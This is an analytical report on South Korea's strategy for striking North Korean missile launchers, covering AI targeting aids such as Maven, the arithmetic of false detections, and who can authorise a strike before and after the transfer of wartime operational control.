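India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to give each other at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests. A similar agreement in Korea would make an announced launch less alarming and an unannounced one more so. Suppose North Korea announced 90 per cent of its tests and faked an announcement before 30 per cent of attacks. If launch preparations had a 1 in 100 prior chance of being for an attack, a notice would cut that chance to about 0.3 per cent, and the absence of one would raise it to about 7 per cent. Today the absence of a notice means almost nothing, because the North seldom gives notice of missile launches. Under an agreement, however, a clerical failure to announce a test could look like the start of a war. North Korea also has a military reason to refuse, since the allies would know when to watch for its launchers.

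A hotline would be most useful in the hours or days before a launch. Once a launcher is in the open, South Korea may have only minutes to decide. In that time, someone in Pyongyang would have to answer, find out what the crew was doing and convince Seoul that the explanation was true. An attacker would also claim to be running a test. Asking about a particular launcher would also reveal that Seoul had found it.

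North Korea stopped answering the regular lines to the South in April 2023, but in October 2024 its army said it had telephoned US forces before starting to fortify the border, to prevent misjudgement. Such calls could also help North Korea interpret what the allies are doing. In November 2026 it called the allied exercise Iron Mace a rehearsal for nuclear war, according to Reuters' *North Korea says US-South Korea nuclear drill shows need* (2026). If Pyongyang believed this during a crisis, it might disperse its launchers, and Seoul would then have to decide whether they were being prepared for an attack.

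## What AI tools do between detection and strike

An AI decision-support system is software that sorts sensor data and recommends targets or weapons, which a person accepts or rejects. It can mark a launcher in a satellite image and propose an aircraft to hit it, but it has no access to the crew's orders, so it does little to help determine their intent. The best-documented example is the US military's Maven Smart System, which American forces used in the 2026 war with Iran. South Korea has fielded AI that monitors its border and has tested software that recommends weapons. Most of the systems that would connect detection with strikes are due between 2027 and 2030.

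### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven now covers several programmes, including software that recognises targets in images. The Maven Smart System is the platform staff use to view the software's detections alongside other data and plan strikes.

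Palantir's documents list six basic functions. Battlespace management gives all users the same live picture of the battlefield, and target management covers the targets in it. The system also supports planning and carrying out deliberate strikes, and it displays objects detected by computer-vision models. "Machine-assisted disclosure" helps staff work out which intelligence they may release to allies. Generative AI answers questions in ordinary language and processes documents. The list mentions only deliberate strikes, but the Pentagon's public demonstrations also show a user moving from a live detection to a strike, as a launcher hunt would require.

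Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS infers that it had roughly 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. The US Army is building it into training, according to *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (Stenson, 2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marines opened it to all their commands in October.

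### From an image to a damage report

In the earlier example, a radar satellite detects a long vehicle outside a tunnel. A computer-vision model, trained on images in which people marked launchers, lorries and other objects, draws boxes around possible objects in each new image and gives each box a label and a score. The screen shows only the boxes that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more launchers but also shows more lorries mislabelled as launchers. Maven draws its boxes in yellow, and analysts confirm or correct the labels.

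People could not do this first sorting alone. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite imagery company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts working every day of the year.

The next step, fusion, combines the detection with other data about the same place and time, such as drone video, radar tracks and intercepted radio signals. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into Maven in 2024. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If his rough figures are right, software that did all the collecting would make the work about 33 times faster, even if the analysis took as long as before.

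Fusion works only if the software correctly judges whether two reports concern the same vehicle. Suppose a radio signal comes from somewhere within two kilometres of a detected vehicle, and ten other lorries are also in that area. Any of them may have sent the signal, so it is weak evidence about the detected vehicle.

Large language models can look for patterns across thousands of detections. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, said they can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. Help with interpreting intent seems unlikely to make much difference in Korea, because a model would have the same ambiguous signs as the analysts and no past North Korean missile attacks on the South to learn from.

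The staff then decide whether to nominate the object as a target, which means formally proposing to strike it. In Maven, they can select the detection and continue to the strike in the same system. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems and that people moved detections between them by hand.

An algorithm matches a weapon to the target by ranking the available aircraft and missiles on factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. Suppose the staff expect the launcher to fire in nine minutes and need three minutes to decide, which leaves six for the strike. With the flight times used earlier, the software should reject a cruise missile that needs 11.5 minutes and keep a ballistic missile that needs 3.4 minutes and an aircraft whose bomb needs two. It ranks the aircraft first if speed is the top priority, or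 the missile first if limiting the risk to pilots is. People choose those priorities when they set up the software, often long before the launcher appears.

A user can order the strike from the same screen. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision to shoot. The screen can show the civilian population and friendly forces, but someone still has to judge whether the expected harm is acceptable. People may trust the software's advice too much or too little.

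After the strike, users watch the result through the same sensor feeds. Software can quickly detect that an object has burned or moved, but it may not be able to determine whether the object was a real launcher.

### What the speed claims measure

The best-known claim about Maven is that it let roughly 20 people match the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that had handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps did this in exercises called Scarlet Dragon in 2023 and 2024. The comparison measures staffing at equal performance, so it does not mean that each strike became 100 times faster. An exercise also lacks much of the confusion of a war.

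The claim also has less support than its frequent repetition suggests. CSET cites an earlier study from its own centre. Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* quotes a Palantir architect who had "seen stats" with the same two numbers. These sources seem to repeat a single assessment, and Palantir stands to benefit from it.

The Scarlet Dragon experiments began in late 2020, and Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* gives their goal as 1,000 targets an hour. A 20-person team working at that rate would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each target. That might be enough to confirm a tank on a battlefield but is very little for a launcher if striking it could start a war.

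CSIS writes that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what had been possible before. By 11 March, the twelfth day, Central Command had counted 5,500, an average of about 460 a day. The pace therefore fell after the first day, as one would expect if planners had prepared many of the first targets before the war. The totals also depend on how many aircraft and missiles were available. They include buildings as well as vehicles, and do not show how many of the targets AI found.

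Cooper said that AI can turn processes that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds", which is plausible for the processes he was describing, such as sorting data. Financial News (2026), a South Korean newspaper, went further, writing that the time from detecting a target to striking it was 30 minutes to an hour in Ukraine in 2022 and had since fallen to nearly zero. That cannot be literally true, because even a bomb from a nearby aircraft takes time to arrive.

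An unnamed US official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* credited computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. These figures are hard to use without knowing which steps of the targeting process they cover.

### How accurate the software is

Public accuracy figures are older and scarcer. According to a 2024 Bloomberg report, summarised in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, and Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in snow. Computer vision has improved a great deal since then, so these figures are poor evidence of what Maven can do in late 2026. They are also for tanks rather than missile launchers.

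Newer public claims mostly concern speed, staffing and the number of users. CSIS says that by all accounts Maven has improved dramatically since the 2023–24 exercises, but it gives no error rate. The US Army in Korea has been more open about the accuracy of a mosquito trap it is testing. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), the trap's software identifies local species with more than 90 per cent accuracy, in about 90 seconds instead of up to two weeks.

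Even with a current recognition rate, a commander in Seoul would also need to know how often the model mistakes other objects for launchers. A model that finds 90 per cent of launchers may still be nearly useless if it also marks thousands of lorries as launchers.

### False detections across a whole country

As an illustration, suppose software searches all of North Korea, about 120,000 square kilometres, for 200 launchers. It finds 90 per cent of them and makes one false detection per 100 square kilometres. The software would mark 180 real launchers and 1,200 other objects, so only 13 per cent of its detections would be correct.

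This assumes that all 200 launchers are in the open. If 180 are in tunnels, the software finds 18 of the remaining 20 and still makes 1,200 false detections, so fewer than one detection in 60 is a launcher.

If intelligence narrows the search to 1 per cent of the country, and that area holds 50 launchers in the open, the same software finds 45 of them and makes 12 false detections.

| Search area | Launchers in the open | Launchers found | False detections | Correct detections |
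|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 km² | 200 | 180 | 1,200 | 13% |
| 120,000 km² | 20 | 18 | 1,200 | 1.5% |
| 1,200 km² | 50 | 45 | 12 | 79% |

The software is equally good in every row. The results differ because a smaller search area contains fewer objects that look like launchers, and because someone already knew where launchers were likely to be. Prewar intelligence on bases and the roads out of them, which Hoffmann credited for Israel's success in Iran, narrows the search in the same way.

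Narrowing the search also saves time. If a person needs one minute to check each detection, a 20-person team would take 69 minutes to check the 1,380 detections in the first row, far longer than a 12-minute exposure. The team could check the 57 detections in the last row in about three minutes. But the narrower search would miss any launcher outside the chosen area. If the country had 200 launchers, 155 would go undetected.

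A second sensor can help as much as better software. Suppose it rejects 95 per cent of the false detections and keeps 95 per cent of the true ones. In the first row, that would leave 60 false detections and 171 launchers, and raise the share of correct detections from 13 to 74 per cent. This works only if the two sensors make different mistakes. A metal decoy with a heater inside could fool both a radar and an infrared camera.

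Operators could raise the threshold instead. If a stricter setting cut false detections to one per 1,000 square kilometres but found only 60 per cent of the 200 launchers, it would produce 120 correct detections and 120 false ones, and miss 80 launchers. In a war, a commander might prefer the looser setting because missing a nuclear missile could be worse than bombing a lorry. Before a war, however, bombing a lorry could start the fighting.

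### What exists in Korea

Maven had reached all major US combatant commands by January 2026, according to Sandboxx News. US Forces Korea comes under one of them, Indo-Pacific Command, so its staff can probably use the system. It is unclear how much they use it against North Korean launchers. Brunson's written statement to the Senate does not mention any AI targeting system. Brigadier General Kurt Helphinstine, deputy commander of the US Seventh Air Force in South Korea, told Stars and Stripes that AI can improve surveillance and targeting, but he was describing its potential.

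Accounts of joint exercises describe more conventional work. In Seventh Air Force's *SFK Dragon Spotlight* (2025), American analysts brought "traditional targeting processes" to that summer's main exercise and worked on cooperation with South Korean colleagues. The U.S. Army's *ROK-US Combined Division* describes a mixed American and South Korean division with a responsive combined targeting process. The two armies can evidently choose targets together, but neither account shows that they share AI software for doing so.

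Combined Forces Command directs its forces through the Allied Korea Joint Command and Control System (AKJCCS), in use since 2015. *South Korean Military-AI Integration* (Choi, 2026) reports that South Korea is adding AI to the system to analyse the situation and support decisions, and aims to have the upgrade working by 2029. Seoul hopes to take over wartime operational control (OPCON) in 2028, so a South Korean general could lead the command for a year before the upgrade is ready.

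South Korea's next-generation command system is further off. On 1 December 2026 the defence company Hanwha Systems announced a contract to develop AI for it by May 2030, according to *한화시스템, 전장 판단 돕는 국방 특화 AI 개발…2030년까지 구축* (류, 2026). The planned software, which resembles Maven, would run on closed military networks. It would combine drone and satellite images, radio speech and radar signals in real time, assess threats, recommend weapons and draft courses of action.

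The closest Korean example to a working system is a drill held on 14 October 2026 at a training ground in Yangpyeong, east of Seoul. *Recon, suicide drones spot targets, strike in Army's future warfare drill* (Bahk, 2026) describes 19 reconnaissance drones of nine types sending video to a command post. A drone found a simulated enemy position, software recommended weapons, and officers reviewed the recommendation. The battalion commander made the final decision, and a 120-millimetre mortar fired. Three drones carrying grenades then attacked a simulated group of troops.

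The drill is good evidence that the South Korean army can connect drones, software and a commander at short range. It is much weaker evidence about Kill Chain, because the drones flew over friendly ground, the targets were part of a planned demonstration, and the commander did not have to decide whether to start a war.

The defence ministry opened the first of five planned AI centres two days before the drill. It is in Pangyo, south of Seoul, and will train robots for jobs such as clearing mines, according to *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (Jhoo, 2026). Two of the others, both in Seoul, are more relevant to strikes on launchers. The Yongsan centre will work on command and control with classified data, and the Yangjae centre will work on automated target recognition for the air force.

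| System or programme | Status in December 2026 | Bearing on launcher strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Maven in US combatant commands | Fielded | Direct, but use in Korea is unclear |
| South Korean border surveillance AI | Fielded | Little, because it watches the border |
| Weapon recommendation in the October drill | Tested | Shows one step, at short range |
| Pangyo AI centre | Open | Little, because it trains robots |
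| Yongsan and Yangjae AI centres | Planned | Could improve command and target recognition |
| AI upgrade of the AKJCCS | Planned for 2029 | Would support the combined command |
| AI for South Korea's next command system | Planned for 2030 | Would cover most steps from fusion to weapon choice |

Choi lists identifying targets, tracking them and responding to many at once among the AI goals for Kill Chain. 한 (2026) reports in *AI가 바꾸는 미래 전장…탐지부터 타격까지 하나로 잇는다* that in September 2026 speakers were still urging South Korea to build an AI system linking every step from detection to strike.

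### What breaks the chain

Software learns to recognise launchers from example images, but there are few of North Korean launchers. The country's newest vehicles appear mostly in parades and tests, often in photographs that state media took from the ground, whereas satellite images show them from above, perhaps under a net or halfway into a tunnel. Engineers can make artificial training images from three-dimensional models, but software trained on these may do worse on real images.

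South Korea has made its own shortage worse by keeping classified data separate. It built a shared AI development platform for its forces in 2023, but security rules limited it to unclassified data, while most command and weapons data are secret. *국방 AI, 군사비밀 데이터까지 활용…전군 플랫폼 새로 짠다* (이, 2026) reports that the government plans to fix this by 2027. The 21.4 billion won project is a useful start, but it includes only 16 new high-end graphics processors, and one of its trial uses, predicting the results of howitzer inspections, is far from tracking launchers.

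On cloudy days, only radar satellites can supply images, and these look so different from photographs that engineers have to train separate models for them. Snow changes the background and can hide a vehicle's outline or tracks.

A detection model matches shapes and patterns to its training images, so a good dummy launcher should score highly. Higher-resolution images may expose a crude one. North Korea could also disguise real launchers as lorries, and the model might miss them.

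Outdated databases cause a different error. The software may correctly find a building or vehicle but match it to a record that nobody has updated. Reports have linked this danger to the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Combining more sources does not help if several of them copied the same old record. A launcher's recorded location can go out of date within minutes.

Getting data to the software may be harder than writing the software. CSET studied two other military tasks, supplying ammunition and planning daily air missions, and found that access to data was the main obstacle in both. Units kept much of the data the software needed in PowerPoint slides and their own spreadsheets. In April 2025 the US Government Accountability Office also criticised restrictive data rules in the Pentagon's wider effort to connect its sensors and commanders.

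Sharing data between allies is another barrier. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *KORDEF 2026 held at Camp Humphreys in Pyeongtaek* (2026) lists data sharing between the two militaries among the themes of a defence symposium that April, which suggests the problem was still unsolved. Maven's disclosure tool could speed up the release of American intelligence to South Korea, but only if Washington wants to release it. The limits the US imposed in 2026 were a political choice. Jang Won-joon, a professor at Jeonbuk National University, told Stars and Stripes that the allies should develop shared ways of operating with AI instead of only holding joint exercises.

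Relying on one network or one supplier creates further weak points. Choi warns that an attack on a single hub could paralyse a highly connected command system. Maven's language functions have run on Claude, a model from the US company Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. The label requires contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon products. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said integrating another model into classified systems takes a lot of work. The dispute should have little effect on finding launchers in images, because separate computer-vision models do that.

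### Which minutes AI can save

| Step | What AI can shorten | What it cannot shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Searching an image | The wait for a satellite or drone to look |
| Identification | Comparing data from several sensors | The wait for a second look |
| Nomination | Filling in and passing on data | Establishing the crew's intent |
| Weapon choice | Ranking the options | Moving an aircraft into range |
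| Approval | Gathering facts for the decision | Reaching the right person, weighing the risk of war |
| Strike | Passing on the order | Weapon flight |
| Assessment | Comparing images | The wait for smoke to clear or a new image to arrive |

The South Korean defence company LIG D&A says its AI command system has cut the time from detection to engagement to a tenth of what it was, according to 최 (2026), in *[군대가 바뀐다③] 무인기 수백 대, 누가 지휘하나⋯'AI 지휘통제'가 전쟁의 판 바꾼다*. The company demonstrated the system in May 2026 with four unmanned boats linked to a simulator. The claim comes from the seller and concerns naval combat, but it can be used to test what a similar gain could do for Kill Chain.

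The often-repeated 30-minute breakdown allows five minutes for detection, identification and decision, and 25 for the strike. If AI cut those five minutes to 30 seconds, the total would fall from 30 minutes to 25.5, or by 15 per cent. With a ballistic missile that arrives in 3.4 minutes, the total would fall from 8.4 minutes to 3.9, or by more than half. AI therefore helps most when the weapon is fast or close to the target.

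In both cases, however, most of the time saved comes from cutting decision time from three minutes to 18 seconds. If AI sped up only detection and identification, from two minutes to 12 seconds, the decision window for striking a launcher exposed for 12 minutes would grow from 6.6 minutes to 8.4 with a ballistic missile. With a cruise missile, which would otherwise arrive too late, commanders would have 18 seconds to decide.

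Commanders could use the extra 1.8 minutes to look again, consult a lawyer or call the president's office. They could also fire 1.8 minutes sooner, with the same time for judgement as before. Choi writes that AI in Kill Chain is meant to shorten the strike decision and reduce errors. Those goals can conflict, because a second look takes time and is one of the best ways to catch an error.

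## Who may authorise a strike

During the armistice, a South Korean officer who spots a launcher reports through an entirely South Korean chain of command that ends with the president. In wartime, the officer would probably serve under the US general who leads Combined Forces Command (CFC) and takes orders jointly from both governments. A first strike under Kill Chain fits neither arrangement well, because South Korea would launch it during the armistice and it might start the war.

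### Command in armistice and in war

In 1950 South Korea handed operational control (OPCON) of its forces to the US-led UN Command. Most of those forces moved to the Combined Forces Command (CFC) when the allies created it in 1978. According to the Nautilus Institute's *CFC Command Relationships Orientation* (2012), the US general leading CFC controlled these forces in peace and war until 1994, when South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff (JCS) took over peacetime control.

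The JCS have run the country's daily defence since then, including the first response to any North Korean attack. *Theater-level Command and Alliance Decision-Making Architecture in Korea*, by Creamer, a US Army colonel, describes how the arrangement worked in 2016. CFC had a permanent headquarters but no permanent forces, and received forces only after both governments agreed to transfer them. Accounts of the alliance usually place the transfer at DEFCON 3, one step above Korea's normal alert level. Creamer lists raising the alert and transferring forces as separate decisions for national leaders, so forces need not transfer as soon as the alert is raised.

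CFC's commander takes orders from the Military Committee. The two countries have equal weight in the committee and decide by consensus, so neither government can give CFC an order alone. The full committee has two members from each side plus the CFC commander. A smaller permanent session consists of the JCS chairman and the senior US officer in Korea, who can confer almost immediately. That US officer is also the CFC commander, so he helps to give the orders he carries out. The committee refers sensitive matters to the two defence ministers and the most sensitive to the presidents.

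South Korea also delegates some duties to CFC during the armistice, under an arrangement called Combined Delegated Authority. These duties include war planning, exercises, linking the two countries' networks, crisis management and early-warning intelligence. CFC's staff could therefore help detect a launcher and write the plan for destroying it, but they would have no power to order the strike.

The UN Command answers to the US government rather than to the UN. In a crisis, Brunson's duties as head of the UN Command, CFC and US Forces Korea could conflict. As head of the UN Command he would have to calm the situation, and as head of CFC he would have to prepare to win a war, while Washington might order US Forces Korea to start evacuating American civilians.

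The UN Command has little power to stop a South Korean strike. Its commander can ask for South Korean units to pull back from a clash, but the request goes through CFC and the JCS chairman, takes time and depends on South Korean cooperation. By 2016, according to Creamer, the allies had used the delegated authority only once in connection with a clash, to recover a South Korean patrol boat sunk in 2002. More often the UN Command investigates afterwards. In December 2022 North Korean drones crossed into the South, and Seoul sent its own drones into the North in response. A month later the UN Command found that both sides had violated the armistice.

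### The chain inside South Korea

The president's orders go to the defence minister and then to the JCS chairman, who commands the combat forces on the minister's behalf. The chairman formally has more operational power than his American counterpart, who advises the president but commands no forces. But Creamer, writing in 2016, found that the chairman often puts off decisions the American would make himself, and waits instead for guidance from the ministry or the president's office. The habit may have weakened since, but such a delay would reduce the chance of hitting a launcher while it is in the open.

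Under South Korea's constitution, the State Council (the cabinet) deliberates on declarations of war and other important military matters. It is unclear whether a single missile strike would count. Even if it did, a president with a few minutes to decide could hardly convene the cabinet, so any deliberation would have to take place earlier in the crisis.

The Strategic Command, founded in 2024, sits below the JCS chairman. The government created it to bring Hyunmoo missiles, F-35 fighters and missile-carrying submarines under one headquarters, although they belong to different services. 차 and 양 identified a problem this should help with, which is that each service ran its own strike systems. A single headquarters can choose whichever weapon will arrive first without asking the army, navy and air force in turn. It can recommend a strike and carry one out, but its commander did not gain the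 president's authority to start a war.

The Strategic Command's place in the wartime chain of command is less clear. Seoul decides which of its forces to hand to CFC, and no public list shows whether the command's missiles are among them. If they are not, South Korea could keep firing them on its own authority after the rest of its forces had come under CFC. The two headquarters would then need to make sure they did not both fire at one launcher while another escaped.

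### A launcher appears before the alert

Suppose tension is high but the allies have not yet raised the alert. The Strategic Command identifies a launcher two minutes after it leaves its tunnel, and the launcher will be exposed for 12 minutes. For a ballistic missile fired from 200 kilometres away to arrive in time, someone must order the strike within the next 6.6 minutes.

Briefing the JCS chairman, the minister and the president for one minute each would leave 3.6 minutes. A two-minute call between the chairman and the senior US officer would reduce this to 1.6. If the US officer then needed two minutes to consult Washington, the deadline would pass before anyone had decided. These times are assumptions, and a conference call could save most of this time if everyone were already on the line. A meeting of the full Military Committee would come too late, since Creamer estimates that it may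 take several hours to arrange.

The main public documents do not require South Korea to get American approval before a strike. Under the 1953 Mutual Defense Treaty, the two countries consult when either believes that an outside attack threatens it, but neither needs the other's consent to use force. Since 1994, no American officer has controlled South Korean forces while the armistice is in force. As far as the alliance is concerned, the president of South Korea can therefore order a strike with South Korean weapons on his own authority. The armistice is a separate constraint, since it commits the commanders on both sides to stop hostilities and stay out of each other's airspace. Whether international law permits a first strike is a further question.

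Washington would still expect Seoul to consult it before a strike. About 28,500 American troops are stationed in South Korea, and a North Korean reply could kill many of them. Their commander would also want time to disperse aircraft and alert missile defence crews. A South Korean president would have reason to consult too, because South Korea would need American help if the strike led to war. Most analysts assume that the president would do so if there were time, but they infer this from the two countries' interests and past behaviour.

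South Korea would not necessarily need American weapons to hit one launcher. It builds its own Hyunmoo missiles, and in 2021 Washington lifted the last limits on their range. Its F-35s depend on American spare parts and data, but a cutoff would take weeks to ground them. American sensors matter much more, because South Korea could find some launchers without help but would often need American intelligence to know where to look. The United States could withhold that intelligence, as the dispute of 2026 showed, but it would have to do so before the launcher appeared to affect a decision made in minutes.

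| Question, before the alert is raised | What public documents establish | What analysts have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Who can order a South Korean strike? | The president, through the minister and the JCS chairman | How much he would leave to the military |
| Must Washington consent? | The treaty requires consultation, not consent | Seoul would probably ask if it had time |
| Can CFC order the strike? | Not without both governments | Its staff would probably help to plan it |
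| Can Washington stop Seoul? | It has no control over South Korean forces in armistice | It could withhold intelligence or threaten to stand aside |
| Can Seoul stop Washington? | US forces answer to the US president | Seoul could object to the use of bases on its soil |

Washington's strongest leverage over Seoul is probably its option to stay out of a conflict. When the US Senate approved the treaty, it recorded its understanding that the United States must help South Korea only against an external attack. Creamer notes that Washington could treat a crisis, at least for a time, as a matter between the two Koreas. That position would be hard to sustain once North Korean missiles hit American bases, but the threat of it could make a South Korean president hesitate.

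Seoul has less control over an American strike. In August 2017, when President Trump was threatening the North, President Moon declared that no one could take military action on the peninsula without South Korea's consent. This was a political claim, and the United States could attack from submarines or Guam-based bombers without using South Korean territory.

If the allies had already raised the alert and given CFC control, a strike by its forces would need both governments' approval. The allies might also respond jointly before transferring control of any forces. Creamer describes an informal understanding that, in a crisis moving too fast for a handover, the JCS would keep control but take guidance from the Military Committee. Some South Korean officials have distanced themselves from this understanding. Even in war, each president keeps ultimate command of his own forces. In October 1950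 South Korea's president sent troops across the 38th parallel over the objections of the American commander who controlled them, and in June 1953 he had prisoners of war released to derail the armistice talks.

### Yeonpyeong and the rules of engagement

On 23 November 2010 North Korea fired about 170 shells at Yeonpyeong, a South Korean island near the North's coast, and killed two marines and two civilians. Marines on the island fired back with howitzers 13 minutes after the shelling began. South Korean fighter jets took off but did not attack.

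Robert Gates, who was US defence secretary at the time, later wrote in his memoir *Duty* (2014) that South Korea's original plans for retaliation were "disproportionately aggressive, involving both aircraft and artillery". He, President Obama and other senior US officials called their South Korean counterparts repeatedly over several days, and South Korea did not go beyond artillery fire. Gates had some reason to present Washington as the calming influence, but his account is consistent with what happened.

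The marines had fired back before those calls could have had any effect, so American pressure limited only what came next. Washington had no authority to forbid an air strike and had to persuade Seoul not to launch one. Yeonpyeong is therefore good evidence that the United States can talk Seoul out of further retaliation when there are days to do it, but poor evidence that it could stop a strike on a launcher that will fire in ten minutes. By then, the Americans could rely only on what they had told the South Korean president earlier in the crisis.

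The shelling also changed South Korea's rules of engagement, which govern when units may fire. Until then, units were generally supposed to reply with similar weapons and a similar amount of fire. Kim Kwan-jin, who became defence minister days after the attack, told front-line troops to act first and report later. His ministry also threatened the guns that fired, the units that supported an attack and the commanders behind it. In March 2013 the South Korean and US militaries signed a plan for responding to North Korean provocations, with South Korea leading and the United States supporting. Its consultation procedures would give the United States some say even in a South Korean response.

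These rules can allow fire into North Korea, because the guns that shell the South are usually there. But they are meant for troops already under attack. A launcher with its missile raised has not yet fired, and it may be hundreds of kilometres from the nearest South Korean unit. The full rules are secret, but permission to return fire almost certainly does not allow a local officer to order a Kill Chain strike. American rules also let a unit defend itself against "hostile intent", meaning the threat of imminent force, but national leaders would still have to decide whether to strike deep inside North Korea to protect Seoul.

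Standing permission to fire has not always produced a fast response. In August 2015 South Korea returned artillery fire more than an hour after the first North Korean shots across the border, largely because it needed time to establish what had happened. Permission to fire cannot remove that delay. In May 2020, when North Korean bullets hit a guard post, South Korean troops took 32 minutes to return fire, partly because a machine gun failed.

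### The transfer of wartime control

South Korea has been trying to regain wartime operational control (OPCON) of its forces for about 20 years. Under a plan agreed in 2007, the allies would have dissolved Combined Forces Command (CFC) and set up separate commands, with the American one in support. In 2018 they decided instead to keep CFC under a South Korean general with an American deputy. 38 North's *No More Delays* (2022) presents the transfer as the last stage of a long shift from nearly one-sided American control to South Korean leadership.

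*Korea seeks to complete key OPCON verification, set transfer year by Dec* (Bahk, 2026) lists three conditions for the transfer. South Korea must be able to lead the combined defence, the allies must be able to counter the North's nuclear weapons and missiles, and the security situation must allow a stable handover. The allies are testing the future command in three stages. The first evaluation took place in August 2019, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2019). In November 2025 the two defence ministers agreed to seek certification of the second stage, called full operational capability, in 2026.

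Bahk's *Seoul expects substantive progress on OPCON transfer at early 2027 defense talks* (2026) reports that South Korea and the United States finished the second-stage assessment for the transfer of wartime operational control (OPCON) during that year's Ulchi Freedom Shield exercise. By early December, they had set no date for completing the verification and no target year for the transfer.

Seoul wants the OPCON transfer by 2028, while Brunson has named the first quarter of 2029, as Bahk (2026) reports in *Seoul pushes back against US signal for OPCON transfer delay*. The dates are only about a year apart, but the argument over standards could cause a much longer delay. In October Brunson said that North Korea's progress had changed the conditions and that the allies had "new standards which we have to uphold". A South Korean defence ministry spokeswoman replied that the transfer would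 never happen if the goalposts kept moving, though she called this her personal view. A week later a senior US official said the requirements had not changed, according to The Korea Times' *US cites evolving 'threat environment' amid debate over OPCON transition* (2026).

Seoul had hoped to settle a target year at the 58th Security Consultative Meeting, the defence ministers' annual talks. The meeting slipped from October 2026 to November and then to December, and on 28 October the ministers postponed it to early 2027, according to Bahk's *Korea-US annual security meeting pushed to early 2027* (2026). The Pentagon blamed scheduling conflicts. The ministers still planned to meet in Washington in December.

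The structure of the future command is again in question. The Korea Times' *Korea, US float 'parallel' combined command structure after OPCON transition* (2026) reported on 2 December that the allies were informally discussing two separate commands, much as in the 2007 plan. Observers attribute this partly to American discomfort with putting US troops under a foreign general. Five days later, South Korea's defence ministry denied that the allies had agreed to dissolve CFC and said the structure was undecided, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea says post-OPCON transition command setup with US still undecided* (2026).

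### What transfer would change for a strike

If a launcher appears before the alert, the transfer would change almost nothing about who orders the strike. South Korea's president already controls his forces in armistice and would continue to. He would have the same few minutes to decide, and Washington would still have reasons to want a call.

In war, a South Korean general would lead CFC and could approve strikes within guidance from both governments. He might reach the JCS and the Strategic Command faster than an American would, because he shares a language and much of his training with their officers. But under the current plan he would still answer to both governments, and Seoul could not use him to bypass Washington. The Korea Economic Institute's *Can Seoul Take the Lead & The Alliance Expand Its Aperture?* argues that CFC does not override either country's sovereign authority even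 now, and that some South Korean supporters of the transfer seem unaware of this.

It is unclear whether the new commander could order American aircraft to attack. Bahk's *Korea's role in combined command set to grow after OPCON transfer* (2026) quotes a retired South Korean general, Ahn Gwang-chan, who asks whether US forces would come under the commander's control or only coordinate with him. If an American drone or stealth fighter was closest to a launcher and he could only request it, the request could delay the strike too long. The allies could avoid this by agreeing on such requests in advance. The Korea Times' *Former USFK commanders raise concerns over command structure after OPCON transfer* (2026) reports that Walter Sharp, a former commander of US forces in Korea, also questioned who would approve war plans after the transfer.

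Two separate commands would make a bigger difference, because South Korea could then order wartime strikes by its own forces without seeking agreement in the Military Committee. But American sensors and aircraft would be under a different headquarters, and each command might be slower to learn what the other was about to hit. Paul LaCamera, another former US commander, warned that the allies might settle on an arrangement that would work poorly in a conflict.

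New sensors could give Seoul more independence in deciding whether to strike than a South Korean commander of Combined Forces Command would. If South Korea bought more satellites and drones to meet the conditions for the transfer of wartime operational control, its president would depend less on American intelligence when making that decision. Washington would have less influence over it, whoever led the command. Shin Beom-chul, a former vice defence minister, doubts that South Korea is expanding its surveillance and reconnaissance fast enough.

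## How much human judgement is left

When one launcher comes out and commanders have several minutes, a person can study the evidence and decide whether to strike it, but nobody has time to do that for each launcher when dozens come out together. People can still control the strikes, but they have to make more of their judgements before the launchers appear.

### Four ways to control a strike

Human control is closest when an officer chooses each target, looking at the evidence on one launcher and approving or rejecting that strike. A commander can instead approve a list that staff or software have drawn up. Commanders can use Maven to generate such lists by criteria like radar station or missile battery, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

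With a veto, strikes go ahead unless someone stops them. Commanders may instead set rules days or months in advance for what may be struck, such as any launcher that two sensors have detected with its missile raised during an alert. Staff or software then apply the rules.

Militaries say that a human is "in the loop" if the system cannot proceed without a person's approval, and "on the loop" if it proceeds while someone monitors it and can intervene. Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that neither arrangement guarantees control, because the person may not understand the system, may be unable to follow every step, or may be too slow to intervene.

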